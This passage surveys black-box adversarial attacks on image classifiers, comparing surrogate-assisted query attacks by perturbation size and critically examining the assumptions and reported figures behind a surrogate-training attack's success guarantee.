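The table shows the average perturbation length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) in untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

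| Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

An attack with three surrogates finds a smaller perturbation in 2,000 queries than an attack without surrogates finds in 8,000. After 10,000 queries, the root mean square change is about one brightness level with three surrogates and three levels without any.

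The benefit depends on how well the surrogates match the target. Against a Swin transformer, a ResNet-50 surrogate barely changed the length after 10,000 queries (9.6 compared with 9.9 without a surrogate), but adding four transformers reduced it to 2.6. Against ViT, ResNet-50 alone helped at first but ended up doing worse than no surrogate (5.2 compared with 4.6). Measuring g along a surrogate's gradient takes several queries, which the attacker wastes if the gradient is uninformative. In targeted attacks on ViT, even two surrogates did worse than none after 10,000 queries (17.1 compared with 13.9).

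A surrogate can also supply the starting direction. When Ma and colleagues started from a white-box attack on a surrogate, the perturbation on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries was 12.2, compared with 18.1 from the ordinary start. By 10,000 queries, the ordinary start gave a slightly smaller perturbation (4.0 compared with 4.5).

### A guarantee and its assumptions

The attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's own answers. Liu and colleagues noted in 2016 that other researchers had already used this approach against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, add a mathematical guarantee that the attack will succeed within a fixed number of rounds:

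1. Query the target on 300 images, including the one to attack, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
2. Attack the surrogate with MI-FGSM, and submit the result to the target.
3. If the target isn't fooled, add the failed image and the target's answer to the training data, and retrain the surrogate.
4. Shrink the search region around the failed image and return to step 2.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The surrogate must fit all its training images with a minimum margin m, its output must not change faster than a fixed rate G, and the attack must fool the surrogate in every round. If the search region starts with radius r and shrinks by a factor t each time, success comes by round n at the latest, where

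n − 1 ≥ ln(G · r / m) / ln(1/t)

The retrained surrogate gives the correct label at the failed image. Since its output changes at a limited rate, it must also give that label everywhere within m/G of that image. Once the search region is smaller than this, no image in it can fool the surrogate. This would contradict the third assumption, so the attack must have fooled the target earlier.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on the third assumption. If the target classifies every image in the starting region correctly, the attack can't succeed and at least one assumption must fail, so the theorem does not prove that every network has an adversarial example nearby.

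The experiments used t = 0.99 and r = 0.125. With invented but plausible values of G = 50 and m = 0.1, the formula gives more than 400 rounds, each needing at least one query. The ImageNet attacks used about 490 queries on average, but 300 of those were for the initial training data. That left about 190 for the rounds, so the guarantee probably didn't cover these attacks.

The attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 test images. The largest change to any pixel averaged 39/255, compared with 46/255 for the best competing method, which also always succeeded. The 39/255 average exceeds the stated search radius of about 32/255, which should be impossible if both use the same scale. It is also more than twice the usual budget of 16/255. With that smaller budget, OPS fooled unseen standard networks on 96.5% of images without any queries. Training a surrogate on the target's outputs is therefore most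 useful when the attacker has no good public surrogate.
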